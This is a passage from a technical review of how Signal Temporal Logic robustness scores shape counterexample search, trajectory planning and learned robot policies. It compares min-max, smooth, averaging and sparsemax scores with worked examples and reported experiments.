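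Under a requirement to hold each newly selected gear for at least 2.5 seconds, a drive that holds a gear for 2.6 seconds is close to failing and one that holds it for 20 seconds is not. If being in the right gear always has a margin of 0.5, both drives score 0.5, because the min-max score does not measure duration. Donzé and Maler's time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time, would be a more informative target for the search.

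A plateau can arise without masking, even in a formula with only one predicate. But masking can also put a search on a plateau, when a part of the formula with few possible values sets the score. This happened in the search for a gentle drive, where Breach usually stopped well before its time ran out because its scores no longer changed. Sato and colleagues attribute this to the gear condition, which had come to dominate the score and was hard to improve.

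A plateau hinders the search most when counterexamples are rare. Random sampling falsified AT52 and AT53, which also concern the gear, in all ten runs, after an average of 4.1 and 18.6 simulations. It falsified AT51 in one run of ten, after 923 simulations, and AT54 in three, after an average of 932. FReaK falsified AT51 and AT54 in every run, after an average of 8.7 and 2.4 simulations. Its learned model of the car may supply the information that the score lacks. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest giving their own tool similar help by explaining in the prompt how engine speed determines the gear.

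## Effects on planned trajectories and controllers

Planning reverses the search for counterexamples, because the optimiser looks for inputs that make a system meet its requirement. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) translates STL formulas into linear inequalities over ordinary and yes/no variables, in two versions. The first only requires the planned trajectory to satisfy the formula, so the score is a constraint that decides which plans are allowed, and the planner can minimise another quantity, such as energy use. The second also maximises the score, which makes it an objective that ranks the plans.

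### The score as a constraint

Suppose a cart starts at x = 0 and moves by its input u at each step. It must keep x at or above 1 from step 5 to step 10, and the planner minimizes the sum of the squared inputs. The optimal plan moves the cart 0.2 at each of the first five steps, for a sum of 0.2, and then holds it at exactly 1. The plan's robustness score is 0 because the cart is on the limit for all six samples. Any backward push, however small, breaks the requirement.

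This plan meets the constraint "score at least 0", and minimising effort produces it. If the constraint is "score at least 0.1", the minimum-effort plan moves 0.22 at each step and has an effort of 0.242, which is 21% more. The new plan also only just meets its constraint, but it still satisfies the specification under every uniform disturbance smaller than 0.1.

The min-max score suits this use well. If an "always" scores at least 0.1, every sample in its window has a margin of at least 0.1, and the same holds for every part of an "and". Plans with equal scores cause no problem, because the cost function ranks them. Scale is still a problem, because 0.1 may mean 10 centimetres in one part of the formula and a tenth of a percentage point of battery charge in another.

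### The score as an objective

Suppose a robot, treated as a point, must pass through a doorway 0.4 metres wide. Its clearance there is at most 0.2 metres, so no plan can score above 0.2. Two plans go through the middle of the doorway, but one later stays at least 2 metres from a staircase and the other passes it at 0.21 metres. Both have the highest possible score, so a solver may return either.

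Ilyes and colleagues consider the worst point a reasonable target when a planner computes the whole trajectory in advance, because improving that point makes the whole trajectory more robust. They are right if the disturbance is uniform, since a push slightly above 0.2 breaks both plans at the doorway. But the plans differ a great deal if the robot slips more near the staircase than in the doorway.

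Adding a small energy penalty to the objective breaks the tie, but often in favour of a worse plan. Among the plans that score 0.2, the optimiser then prefers the one that uses the least energy. If the shortest route cuts close to the staircase, the robot will pass it at 0.2 metres, because coming that close does not lower the score. An engineer can avoid this with a second optimisation that holds the score at 0.2 and maximises the clearance everywhere outside the doorway.

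Mehdipour and colleagues encountered such ties when they compared the min-max score with their averaging-based score, AGM robustness. A simulated robot had to stay in a starting area for five steps, visit one region between steps 6 and 10 and another between steps 11 and 15, and avoid an obstacle. Each region is 2 units across at its narrowest, so its centre is 1 unit from the nearest edge and no plan can score above 1. Gurobi, a commercial solver, found two different trajectories that both scored 1.

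The solver reached the full margin only at step 10 in the first region and step 15 in the second. These are the last steps the requirement permits, so a one-step delay would push the best moment past the deadline. The score does not reflect this. A plan that maximised AGM robustness also headed for the centres of the regions, but it was inside the first region at two steps, 9 and 10. The paths may differ partly because Gurobi needed a linearised model of the robot's motion, while the AGM planner used the original.

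### A test with noise

Mehdipour and colleagues also tested whether longer visits help when something disturbs the robot. The robot had to visit one region during steps 1 to 5 and another during steps 6 to 10. The regions were 1 unit wide, which caps the min-max score at 0.5. The planner that maximised a smooth approximation of the min-max score reached this cap by visiting the centre of each region once, at steps 3 and 6. Under the AGM plan, the robot was in the first region at steps 3 and 4 and in the second at steps 7, 8 and 9.

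They then added Gaussian noise to the inputs of both plans in 100 simulations, with several noise levels. The plan from the smoothed min-max score failed in 58% of cases and the AGM plan in 41%. If each percentage comes from 100 runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 60.

The result supports the earlier argument that an "eventually" with several good samples has more ways to survive random noise. In one disturbed run, the AGM plan still met the requirement, but at different steps from the ones planned. Several features of the test limit what follows from it:

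- The robot replayed a fixed list of inputs and never corrected its course. Each step's error therefore stayed in the position for the rest of the run. A controller that measures its position and replans would remove much of this error, whichever score it used.
- The baseline was a smooth approximation of the min-max score. Its plan happened to reach the highest exact score too, but other plans tie with it at 0.5, and some of them stay longer in the regions.
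- The formula contained only "eventually". Averaging helps most there, and the test gives no evidence about "always", where a good average can hide a near miss.
- The AGM plan still failed in two cases out of five, so maximising it was no substitute for a margin matched to the noise.

### Where the gradient goes

Solvers such as Gurobi can maximise the exact min-max score for linear systems. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) explain in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* that this requires a new integer variable for every predicate at every time step, and that solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. The 15-step task above already needed 70 of them. Many planners therefore use gradient ascent, which computes how the score changes with each input and repeatedly adjusts the inputs slightly to raise it.

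*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) splits the gradient into two factors: how the score changes with the signal, and how the signal changes with the inputs. For the min-max score, the first factor is zero except at the critical time. The second factor applies the correction at that time to earlier inputs. If the cart's critical time is step 7, for example, the inputs of the first seven steps all receive the same correction, because each shifts the position at step 7 equally, and later inputs receive none.

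Suppose a robot passes a wall on its left at time step 4 with 0.10 metres to spare and a wall on its right at time step 9 with 0.12. The gradient depends only on the clearance from the left wall, so it moves the robot to the right. A move of 0.05 metres raises the first clearance to 0.15 and lowers the second to 0.07, because the shift carries over to later time steps. The critical time is now step 9, and the gradient points left. Smaller gradient steps reduce this oscillation and eventually bend the path between the walls, but progress is slow because each one increases the clearance from one wall and may reduce the clearance from the other.

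*Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) names this accumulation of gradients at a single point as a weakness and proposes a score that uses a weighted sum over the time window to spread them out. The more common remedy is a smooth surrogate. The log-sum-exp surrogate replaces the minimum of m margins by

−(1/β) · ln( e^(−βa₁) + e^(−βa₂) + … + e^(−βa_m) )

and the maximum by the same expression without the two minus signs in front of β. The parameter β sets the sharpness. Each margin now receives a share of the gradient proportional to e^(−βa), so small margins receive most of it. The table shows the effect for an "always" over four samples with margins 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

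| β | Smooth minimum | Share of the gradient at the weakest sample | Share at each other sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.33 | 43% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 95% | 2% |

With β at 2, more than half of the gradient reaches the comfortable samples, but the score is negative even though the signal meets the requirement. Raising β to 10 makes the score nearly exact but returns almost all of the gradient to the critical time. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) gives the largest possible error as ln(m)/β, where m is the number of samples. Keeping the error within 0.01 over a window of 1,000 samples would require a β of about 690. Kapoor and colleagues say the usual compromise in deep learning is to start with a low β and raise it during the optimisation.

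A smooth surrogate does not remove locality, because the more closely it approximates the minimum, the closer it comes to giving equal scores to plans with the same minimum. Uzun and colleagues make the same criticism of smooth versions of the score in optimisation. In another of Mehdipour and colleagues' tasks, a plan that maximised the log-sum-exp score with β at 10 visited two regions for one step each, while the AGM plan visited them for two and three steps.

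### False passes

The log-sum-exp surrogate underestimates the true minimum and overestimates the true maximum, and overestimating the maximum can make a failing plan pass. Suppose an "eventually" operator covers four samples that all miss the target by 0.05. The min-max score is −0.05. With β at 10, the log-sum-exp score is −0.05 + ln(4)/10, or about +0.09. A planner that accepts any positive score would accept this plan, although it never reaches the target. Requiring the smooth score to exceed its largest possible error restores soundness but also rejects some good plans.

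Gilpin and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the maximum with a weighted average of the margins, in which larger margins have exponentially larger weights. An average never exceeds its largest term, so the four failing samples score −0.05. They keep the log-sum-exp minimum and first rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to predicates. Every approximation is then at or below the exact value, so a positive score guarantees that the formula is satisfied. However, the score of an "eventually" has a negative derivative with respect to any margin far enough below the average, so slightly raising such a margin lowers the score.

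Two parameters, one for the minimum and one for the maximum, set how closely the score follows min-max. With both at 2, a simulated robot arrived early in each target region and stayed for several steps, much as AGM plans do. With both at 10, the planner found a path through a narrow tunnel between obstacles, which a conservative score would have kept it from finding. Gilpin and colleagues could not find a satisfying path through this tunnel with AGM robustness.

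Gilpin and colleagues also compared the three scores from random starting positions, with at least 20 runs each, and measured the exact min-max score of the resulting plans. The average was 0.174 for their own score, −0.120 for log-sum-exp and −5.467 for AGM, so on average the AGM plans fell far short of the requirement. This contrasts with the favourable results of Mehdipour and colleagues, but the comparison is uneven. The AGM planner ran in different software with a different optimiser, and it stopped after about half a second on average, while the others took about 12 seconds. Gilpin and colleagues suspect that AGM did poorly because its score has many local optima, which can trap a gradient method, and because it isn't smooth, which makes it hard to optimise.

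*Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (2026) does not use its smooth surrogate score to decide whether a trajectory satisfies the formula. An implicant is one way of satisfying a formula, such as reaching the goal at step 4 and keeping to the left of an obstacle. The method computes a reference trajectory from the smooth score and a cost, with a weight that balances the two, and uses this trajectory to decide which implicants to try first and where to start the solver. The reference trajectory itself need not satisfy the formula.

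### A short violation in a long wait

Spreading the gradient can also do harm. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, consider a robot arm that hands a part to a person. The arm must stay out of the zone where the person reaches until it has picked up the part. Suppose it crosses the zone for a third of a second, then waits at the edge before picking up the part. Fewer than twenty of the hundreds or thousands of samples violate the requirement. The correction should go to those few, but a log-sum-exp gradient gives every waiting sample a small share, and the shares add up as the wait gets longer.

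Their remedy uses the sparsemax robustness described earlier, in which only margins near the extreme one count. For a maximum, the method chooses a non-negative weight p for each margin z, with the weights adding up to 1, so as to maximise

(the sum of p·z) − (γ/2) · (the sum of p²)

The penalty on squared weights discourages putting all the weight on one margin, so margins nearly tied for the largest share it. Any margin too far from the largest gets a weight of exactly zero. The weights are also the gradient. With a constant shift, the result is below the true maximum by at most γ/2, regardless of the number of samples. The minimum works the same way with the signs reversed.

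Because the sparsemax score never exceeds the exact score, requiring a sparsemax score of at least 0.2 ensures an exact score of at least 0.2 at the sampled instants, though not between them. Damera and colleagues prove that the user can calculate, before planning starts, the furthest the sparsemax score can fall below the exact score. They also prove that the share of the gradient on the violating samples has a lower limit that doesn't depend on the length of the recording.

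The table applies their formulas to an "always" operator whose violating samples lie 0.1 below all the others. Both surrogates can be off by up to 0.2, and "sound log-sum-exp" is log-sum-exp with its excess subtracted.

| Violating samples | Other samples | Share on the violating samples, sound log-sum-exp | Share, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 34% | 100% |
| 10 | 40,000 | 5% | 100% |
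| 1 | 400 | 5% | 25% |
| 1 | 40,000 | 0.5% | 25% |

A sharper log-sum-exp would also concentrate on the violation if its largest error were smaller than the gap of 0.1. But the gap depends on the trajectory, which the engineer doesn't know when choosing the sharpness.

In one experiment, a simulated vehicle must stay out of a disc, Red, until it is in a region, Green. Its initial trajectory cuts 0.015 metres into Red, waits just outside, and is then in Green throughout the 21 samples of the window. The "until" operator takes a maximum over 21 candidate moments, all of which have the value −0.015 because they all come after the same violation. The smooth minimum lowers each value to about −0.076. Because the 21 values are equal, the log-sum-exp maximum then adds its largest possible error, 0.1, which gives a positive score of +0.024 to a trajectory that breaks the rule.

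A solver started from this trajectory and minimised effort under a constraint on each of several scores in turn. The table gives the exact min-max score, in metres, of each plan it returned. The generalised means are averaging scores, and the orders −10 and 10 bring them closer to the minimum and maximum.

| Score in the constraint | Exact score when the constraint is "at least 0" | Exact score when it is "at least 0.2" |
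|---|---|---|
| plain log-sum-exp | −0.058 | 0.146 |
| sound log-sum-exp | 0.045 | 0.218 |
| generalised mean, orders 0 and 1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| generalised mean, orders −10 and 10 | below 0.001 | 0.141 |
| sparsemax | 0.087 | 0.248 |

With the constraint at 0, the plain log-sum-exp planner's trajectory went 0.058 metres into Red, deeper than the trajectory it started from. The averaging scores always have the right sign, so their plans satisfied the rule, but minimising effort brought them to the edge of Red, just as it made the cart stop at exactly 1. Raising the constraint to 0.2 did not move the plan for orders 0 and 1 away from the edge, because samples with large margins elsewhere kept its average up. Only the two scores that never exceed the exact one produced plans with the full 0.2 margin. Those plans required 1% and 4% more effort than the plain log-sum-exp plan.

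Results were similar for the robot arm. Its initial trajectories were in the zone for 18 or 19 samples and then waited. As the researchers lengthened the task from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of the gradient on the violating samples fell from 0.216 to 0.036 with either log-sum-exp version and stayed at 1.000 with sparsemax. In 40-second tasks that started with an exact score of −0.05, the typical sparsemax planner first satisfied the requirement after one update, and the typical sound log-sum-exp planner after 17.

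A generalised mean with orders −10 and 10 also needed one update, so sparsemax was not faster than every averaging score. But sparsemax kept a larger margin, with a typical exact score of 0.172 after 100 updates, compared with 0.014 for the generalised mean. That margin required more effort, since the planner had cut effort only to 97% of its initial value with sparsemax, compared with 65% with the generalised mean.

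Damera and colleagues also report that sparsemax rejects plans with small but genuine margins because it understates the exact score, and that in 3 of 32 arm tasks at 40 seconds the planner never met its own constraint. They add that a sample just beyond the cut-off does not affect the gradient, so the solver has no indication that the sample is about to become critical. They claim the speed advantage only for solvers that use first derivatives, and all the results come from simulation.

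Their planners also avoid masking between the main parts of a formula without changing any operator. They impose each part of the outermost "and" as a separate constraint, so when two parts are violated, the solver receives a correction for both. A single constraint on the exact score of the whole formula would provide a correction only for the worse part.

### Choosing among plans that break a rule

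Sometimes no plan can meet every requirement, and the planner has to choose the least bad violation. For example, a car may have to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes two overtaking manoeuvres that swing equally far out of the lane, only one of which returns to it. The lane rule uses the "always" operator, so its min-max score is the negative of the largest deviation, and both manoeuvres get the same score.

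To see how common such ties are, Halder and colleagues drew 21 candidate trajectories by hand at each of two moments of the manoeuvre and scored them with eleven measures. At the later moment the car is already out of its lane. Candidates 10 to 20, which steer back towards the lane, all have the same min-max score, because none of them deviates further than the car does at the start of the candidate. The score in this example doesn't include the past, but the car's present position is enough to determine it, whether the car returns quickly or slowly.

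A smooth approximation hardly helped, since it gave candidates 12 to 20 almost identical scores. A score that measures only duration did worse than min-max. It separated only candidates 18 to 20, which got the car completely back into its lane. A power mean and a score that combines the duration and severity of a violation distinguished the candidates well at both moments.

Halder and colleagues propose a score that keeps the minimum and maximum and changes only the margins. For a violated predicate, the new margin combines the size of the violation with its remaining duration, expressed as a fraction of the planning horizon. Increasing a weight shifts the preference from shallow violations to short ones. The car outside its lane now scores better the sooner it will return, although the worst instant still determines the score.

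They prefer this to averaging because an average mixes time with the parts of a formula. If one part of an "and" fails by 100 and another passes by 0.1, a power mean of order 1 gives about −50, so the mere presence of a second part halves the reported violation. The minimum gives −100, which an engineer can trace to the part that failed.

Halder and colleagues' planner avoids masking between different traffic rules by giving each of its 12 rules its own score. It compares plans rule by rule in order of priority, for example collisions first, then progress, then lane keeping. Strict priority causes another kind of masking, because a trivial difference in a more important rule outweighs a large difference in a less important one. A plan with costs of 3.005 for the more important rule and 100 for the other ranks above a plan with costs of 3.006 and 2. The planner therefore sorts the costs into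 intervals, up to 31 per rule, and treats costs in the same interval as equal.

The planner was also run with each measure at a simulated intersection, where an ambulance approached from behind and the car replanned 70 times. With the min-max score, the car moved aside and steered back, but its score for the lane rule stayed negative for the rest of the run. With the duration score, it drove off the road. With the combined score, it returned quickly, and the lane-rule score stayed positive after the 45th replanning step. The combined score took about twice as long to evaluate for this rule, but it increased the time for a whole planning step only from 355 to 377 milliseconds.

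The evidence that better separation produces better driving comes from one intersection. The 21 candidates show only that the scores differ. Halder and colleagues also measured computing times on 1,750 traffic scenarios, but they did not compare the resulting drives, arguing that their quality depends heavily on the parameters and the rules.

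## Effects on learned policies trained with the score as reward

A planner computes one trajectory for one situation, whereas a learned policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses each action from what the robot currently observes. Training adjusts the rule over many runs to increase its reward. With STL, an engineer can write the requirement as a formula and use its score as the reward instead of designing a reward by hand. Locality and masking then limit what the policy can learn from each run.

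### Turning the score into a reward

There are three common ways to do this.

- Reinforcement learning pays a reward at each time step and adjusts the policy to raise the expected total. The training program can pay the score once, at the last step, or pay the running score at every step.
- Policy search and Bayesian optimisation describe the behaviour by a list of parameters, run it, and use the score of the whole run to choose the next parameters.
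- If the simulator is differentiable, training can follow the gradient of a smooth version of the score back to every action, as gradient-based planners do.

Unlike a true-or-false result, the score distinguishes a trajectory that nearly satisfies the formula from one that falls far short. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy to maximise the expected score and another to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. In two simulated navigation tasks, the first policy achieved a higher expected score and a higher probability of satisfaction.

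A single score at the end of a run gives the learner little information about which action to change. Suppose a robot has 100 steps to visit regions A and B. It misses A by 0.3 metres at step 40 and B by 0.8 metres at step 90, so its score is −0.8. In the next run it reaches A but again misses B by 0.8 metres, and the score is still −0.8. The score doesn't reflect the improvement in the first 40 actions, and the learner has to find out by trial which of the other actions caused the miss at B.

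Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) measured how much a learner gains from more detailed rewards in *TGPO*. Their method splits a formula into subgoals with fixed times, such as reaching A at step 35 and B at step 120, and rewards progress towards the current one. The table gives success rates for a simulated point robot, averaged over ten requirements and seven training runs.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
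| final score only | 11.7% |
| final score, penalty for entering forbidden regions | 46.9% |
| the same, plus a bonus for each completed subgoal | 49.8% |
| final score, penalty, distance to the current subgoal | 84.6% |
| all of these | 89.0% |

The distance to the current subgoal made the largest difference, and the minimum leaves it out whenever another part of the formula scores lower. But masking is only part of the explanation, because any score given only at the end of a run is hard to learn from. The comparison did not include an averaging score, which would have separated the effect of masking from the effect of the delay.

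Rewarding a policy with the running score at every step gives earlier feedback, but under "always" a past near miss then caps every later reward. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) used this reward as a baseline on five simulated systems, from a cart balancing a pole to a robot hand. The task required a position x to exceed 3, later fall below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. A harder version also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target.

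The proposed method uses a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which parts of the requirement the run has met and how much time remains, and gives reward according to its state. It soon satisfied the easier requirement in every test run. The baselines kept up on only one system, and they did much worse on the harder requirement. But the reward machine also serves as the policy's memory, while the baselines relied on stored past values or a recurrent network, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the score alone.

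Bozkurt and colleagues also object to maximising the expected score. A policy that scores 1.4 in half its runs and violates the requirement in the other half, scoring −0.2, averages 0.6, which is higher than the average of a policy that scores 0.5 every time.

*Video2STL* (2026), a method that generates STL formulas from videos, computes the scores of several short formulas over the recent past, divides each by its typical size, applies the hyperbolic tangent and averages the results. One formula then cannot mask another, although masking can still occur inside each formula.

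When training can differentiate through the simulator, the score can work better than a hand-made reward. Zheng, Vasile and colleagues trained policies for a small drone and a robot arm on the log-sum-exp version of the score (*Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, 2026). In one task, the drone had to stay in a region for 0.6 seconds, enter a second region within 2 seconds and then return home. Their method succeeded in 88% of test runs, compared with 45% when they replaced the score with a dense reward and kept the same optimiser.

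This result depended on training 64 policies together. The policies shared improvements and repelled one another so that they explored different behaviours. A single policy trained on the same gradient never succeeded at this task.

### The shadow-lifting test

Varnai and Dimarogonas, in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call masking "the shadowing problem" and give a formal test for whether a score avoids it. For a conjunction of M parts with margins a₁ to a_M, the score has the shadow-lifting property if its partial derivative with respect to each aᵢ is positive wherever all the margins equal the same non-zero number. So when all parts are equally satisfied or equally violated, improving any one of them must raise the score.

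The minimum fails the test, because min(a + ε, a, …, a) = a for every ε > 0.

AGM robustness, the averaging score, passes. But Varnai and Dimarogonas also wanted the score to be sound, to equal a when every part of a conjunction has margin a, to stay between the smallest and largest margins, and to change smoothly when a single smallest margin crosses zero. Multiplying every margin by the same positive number should also multiply the score by that number. Their operator meets all these conditions. Let m be the smallest margin, let dᵢ = (aᵢ − m)/m, and let ν be a positive constant.

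| Case | Score of the conjunction |
|---|---|
| m > 0 | (the sum of aᵢ · e^(−νdᵢ)) / (the sum of e^(−νdᵢ)) |
| m < 0 | (the sum of m · e^(dᵢ) · e^(νdᵢ)) / (the sum of e^(νdᵢ)) |
| m = 0 | 0 |

Both fractions are weighted averages in which the smallest margin has weight 1 and the others have smaller weights. As ν grows, the score approaches the minimum. The remaining operators follow from this one and a change of sign.

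The next table holds one margin at 0.2 and raises the other, with ν = 3, the value in their experiments.

| Other margin | Minimum | AGM | New operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.218 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.203 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.200 |

As one of the larger margins grows, the new score rises at first and then falls back, so improving a part that is already comfortably satisfied lowers the score slightly. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that every score meeting all their conditions must do this. When the smallest margin is close to zero, smoothness forces the score to change one for one with it. Scaling all the margins up turns this case into one with an ordinary smallest margin and enormous other margins, so the score must equal the minimum there too. Since shadow-lifting first makes the score rise above the minimum, it must then fall.

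The condition on multiplication covers only changes that multiply every margin by the same number. Converting rpm to revolutions per hour multiplies only some margins, so the condition does not solve the scale problem.

### The 2020 learning experiment

Varnai and Dimarogonas compared the three scores on a simulated robot with a top speed of 1. For 10 seconds, the robot had to move between two circular regions of radius 0.2, with centres 1.41 apart, and visit each region in every 4-second stretch. The goal was to score at least 0.05 while using as little energy as possible.

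The learner was a version of PI² (policy improvement with path integrals). Each iteration runs a batch of random variations of the current policy and moves the policy towards those with the lowest cost. In this experiment, the cost combined energy with a penalty for a poor score. A fixed controller could also push the robot gently towards the regions at suitable times. The table gives how many of 25 runs ended with a feasible solution.

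| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| min-max | 21 | 25 | 25 |
| AGM | 12 | 7 | 23 |
| new operator | 15 | 25 | 25 |

The new operator met the requirement 20 to 25% sooner than min-max, but without guidance, min-max found a feasible solution six more times out of 25. Chance alone would produce a difference in successes at least this large about one time in nine. The experiment gives good evidence that the new operator learns faster, but no evidence that it learns more reliably.

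AGM robustness did worst, even though it passes the shadow-lifting test. Varnai and Dimarogonas conjecture that it rewards improvements in individual parts so strongly that the learner settles in a local optimum. Suppose two parts both fail by 0.1, and a change satisfies one of them but makes the other fail by 0.15. The AGM score rises from −0.1 to −0.075, while the minimum falls to −0.15 and the new operator's score falls to about −0.149. A learner trained with AGM is rewarded for this change, and may later have to violate the satisfied part again to repair the other.

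The task contains such a trap. The robot could wait in one region from 4 to 6 seconds and visit the other at 3 and 7 seconds, but it would then have to cover a distance of 1.11 in one second, slightly more than it can. AGM robustness favours long stays, so it may have steered the policy toward this schedule. The researchers also suspect that the learner performs poorly because of the jumps in the AGM score, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

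### The 2021 comparison on a robot arm

Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, compared six scores on a simulated seven-joint robot arm. The tip of the arm had to visit three regions, one at some moment between 3 and 4 seconds, another between 8 and 10, and the third between 13 and 15.

The optimiser was either Bayesian optimisation or CMA-ES, the evolutionary method that testers use to search for counterexamples. It adjusted nine parameters, which were the duration and the two horizontal target coordinates of each of three movements. The table gives the share of trials that satisfied the whole requirement and which trial was the first to do so. The "space-time average" score combines the size of the margin with how soon the signal meets the requirement.

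| Score | Bayesian: satisfying trials | Bayesian: first success | CMA-ES: satisfying trials | CMA-ES: first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min-max | 12.7% | 75 | 1.7% | 58 |
| log-sum-exp | 10.0% | 68 | 5.0% | 48 |
| Gilpin and colleagues' smooth score | 29.9% | 33 | 3.5% | 32 |
| AGM | 20.0% | 39 | 3.7% | 50 |
| space-time average | 9.9% | 85 | 0% | never |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas' operator | 27.4% | 51 | 6.7% | 29 |

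Bayesian optimisation learned fastest with Gilpin and colleagues' score, and CMA-ES learned fastest with Varnai and Dimarogonas' operator. At about 25 minutes per trial, running 75 trials instead of 33 takes more than 17 extra hours. The CMA-ES results rest on very few successes, since 1.7% of 60 trials is one trial. Dhonthi and colleagues report no repeated searches, so some of the ranking may be due to chance.

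Shadow-lifting does not predict these results. Dhonthi and colleagues list log-sum-exp and Gilpin and colleagues' score as lacking the property, but both pass the formal test because they use the log-sum-exp minimum, which gives each of M equal margins 1/M of the gradient. Yet log-sum-exp was barely faster than min-max with Bayesian optimisation. The space-time average, which Dhonthi and colleagues list as having the property, did worst with both optimisers.

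### Brief visits and thin margins

Under min-max, a policy that must "eventually" reach a region loses no score by leaving as soon as it has reached its deepest point there. If the reward also penalizes energy use or time, leaving at once is better than staying. For "always", a wider margin raises the score as long as that part of the formula determines the score. A policy benefits from barely satisfying "always" only when the reward stops growing with the margin, which happens when the reward depends only on the sign of the score, when it has a threshold, or when another part of the formula has a smaller margin.

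The 2020 experiment set a threshold for the score, and its best solution barely satisfies the requirement. Varnai and Dimarogonas give the energy cost of that solution as 2.02, which is the cost of touching the two regions in turn at 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, going only 0.05 inside the edge each time. The robot returns to each region exactly 4 seconds after leaving it, so a slight delay breaks the requirement. Successful runs with the new operator converged close to this cost. Maximising the score would have pushed the visits deeper but not made them longer.

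Policies can also be trained to tolerate delay. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes methods that maximise either the probability of achieving a chosen time tolerance or an expected score that combines robustness in time and space.

Bozkurt and colleagues come closest to measuring how a sign-only reward affects margins. Their standard reward machine gives more reward for a larger margin, and they trained a second version that rewards only whether a predicate holds. Policies trained with the two versions satisfied the requirements about equally often, but the sign-only policies generally had lower min-max scores. The highest possible score was 1.5, which requires turning back at ±4.5, midway between the target boundary at 3 and the safety limit at 6. The results are learning curves over five training runs. Their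 averages count every failed run as zero, so they mix the size of the margins with the success rate.

*Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues, 2022) used Varnai and Dimarogonas' operator to improve a skill that a person had demonstrated to a real robot arm, which was to pick up a shaft and insert it into a holder. The formula used "eventually" to require the contact force to be below 2 newtons at some moment. The arm already met this requirement before it touched anything, so it is puzzling that the force during insertion had fallen after 16 trials.

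The researchers attribute the improvement to the score's guidance. The operator counts moments other than the best one, but it gives almost no weight to a moment whose margin is far below the best, such as a hard collision. The researchers did not repeat the optimisation with min-max, so the experiment cannot show which features of the score, if any, reduced the force.

In recent work on policies, the formula usually specifies how long a stay must last. In one task from Zheng and colleagues, the robot must remain in the chosen region for at least 0.5 seconds to succeed. Meng and colleagues give a bonus for a stay if the robot is inside the region at the start and end of the required interval. A robot that left in between would still get this bonus, but its distance reward and final score would be lower.

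Generative planners can instead use the score while producing a trajectory. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and the gradient of the score can steer each step. Kapoor and colleagues generated 128 trajectories this way for each of two formulas, both of which required staying in one region for 10 time units and in another for 5. The trajectories satisfied one formula 52% of the time and the other 63%. *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026) steered a model that generates only actions, using a second learned model to predict their effects. In a can-moving task, violations of the added constraint fell from over 80% to 4%, and the robot still completed the task every time.

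These are all satisfaction rates, which don't show how long a robot stayed in a region beyond the required time or how many successes were narrow. No published study appears to have compared policies trained on different scores by the length of their visits or by the smallest margins of their successful runs. The claim that min-max rewards produce policies that barely satisfy their requirements therefore has good support from the definition of the score but little from measurements of trained policies.

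Zheng and colleagues' tests on a real drone show why such measurements would be useful. In their ping-pong task, the drone had to hit a ball into a target volume. A ball that flew sideways through the volume for an instant would satisfy this "eventually" requirement but would not land in a box. For the real drone, they counted only balls that entered through the top, and they also changed the simulated drone and its protective cage. The success rate in simulation dropped from 11.3% to 0.78%, which they attribute to the stricter requirement and less predictable contact with the ball.

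In the task with the 0.5-second stay, the real drone succeeded in 37 of 60 flights. Zheng and colleagues count a simulated run as a success if its exact score is positive, but they do not report how large the scores were, so their results do not show whether the 23 failures came from behaviour that only narrowly passed in simulation or from differences between the simulator and the real drone that a larger margin would not have offset.

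## Which intended requirements the score misrepresents, and how to state them

An engineer who asks for a high min-max score may have one of several aims. For each of five aims, the table gives one signal that serves it better and one that serves it worse. The speed limit is 120 for 20 seconds. The speed target is at least 100 at some moment in the first 10 seconds. The temperature requirement is at most 110 °C for the coolant and at most 130 °C for the oil.

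| What the engineer means | Requirement | Better signal (score) | Worse signal (score) | Does the score agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| survive any uniform disturbance | speed limit | drives at 117 throughout (3) | cruises at 90, touches 119 once (1) | yes |
| stay at the target for a while | speed target | reaches 105 at 4 s and holds it (5) | touches 106 at 4 s and drops back to 60 (6) | no, reversed |
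| reach the target early | speed target | reaches 103 at 2 s (3) | reaches 105 at 9 s (5) | no, reversed |
| have few or short close calls | speed limit | cruises at 90, touches 119.5 once (0.5) | drives at 119 throughout (1) | no, reversed |
| do well on every requirement at once | temperatures | coolant 108 °C, oil 90 °C (2) | coolant 108 °C, oil 128 °C (2) | no, tied |

Some of these aims conflict, so no single number can satisfy them all. A tailwind that adds 0.7 km/h throughout pushes the brief peak of 119.5 over the limit but leaves the steady 119 legal, so the score ranks the two correctly for an engineer concerned with uniform disturbances. Independent noise is more likely to cause a violation during a long close call than a brief one, so an engineer concerned with that may want the opposite order.

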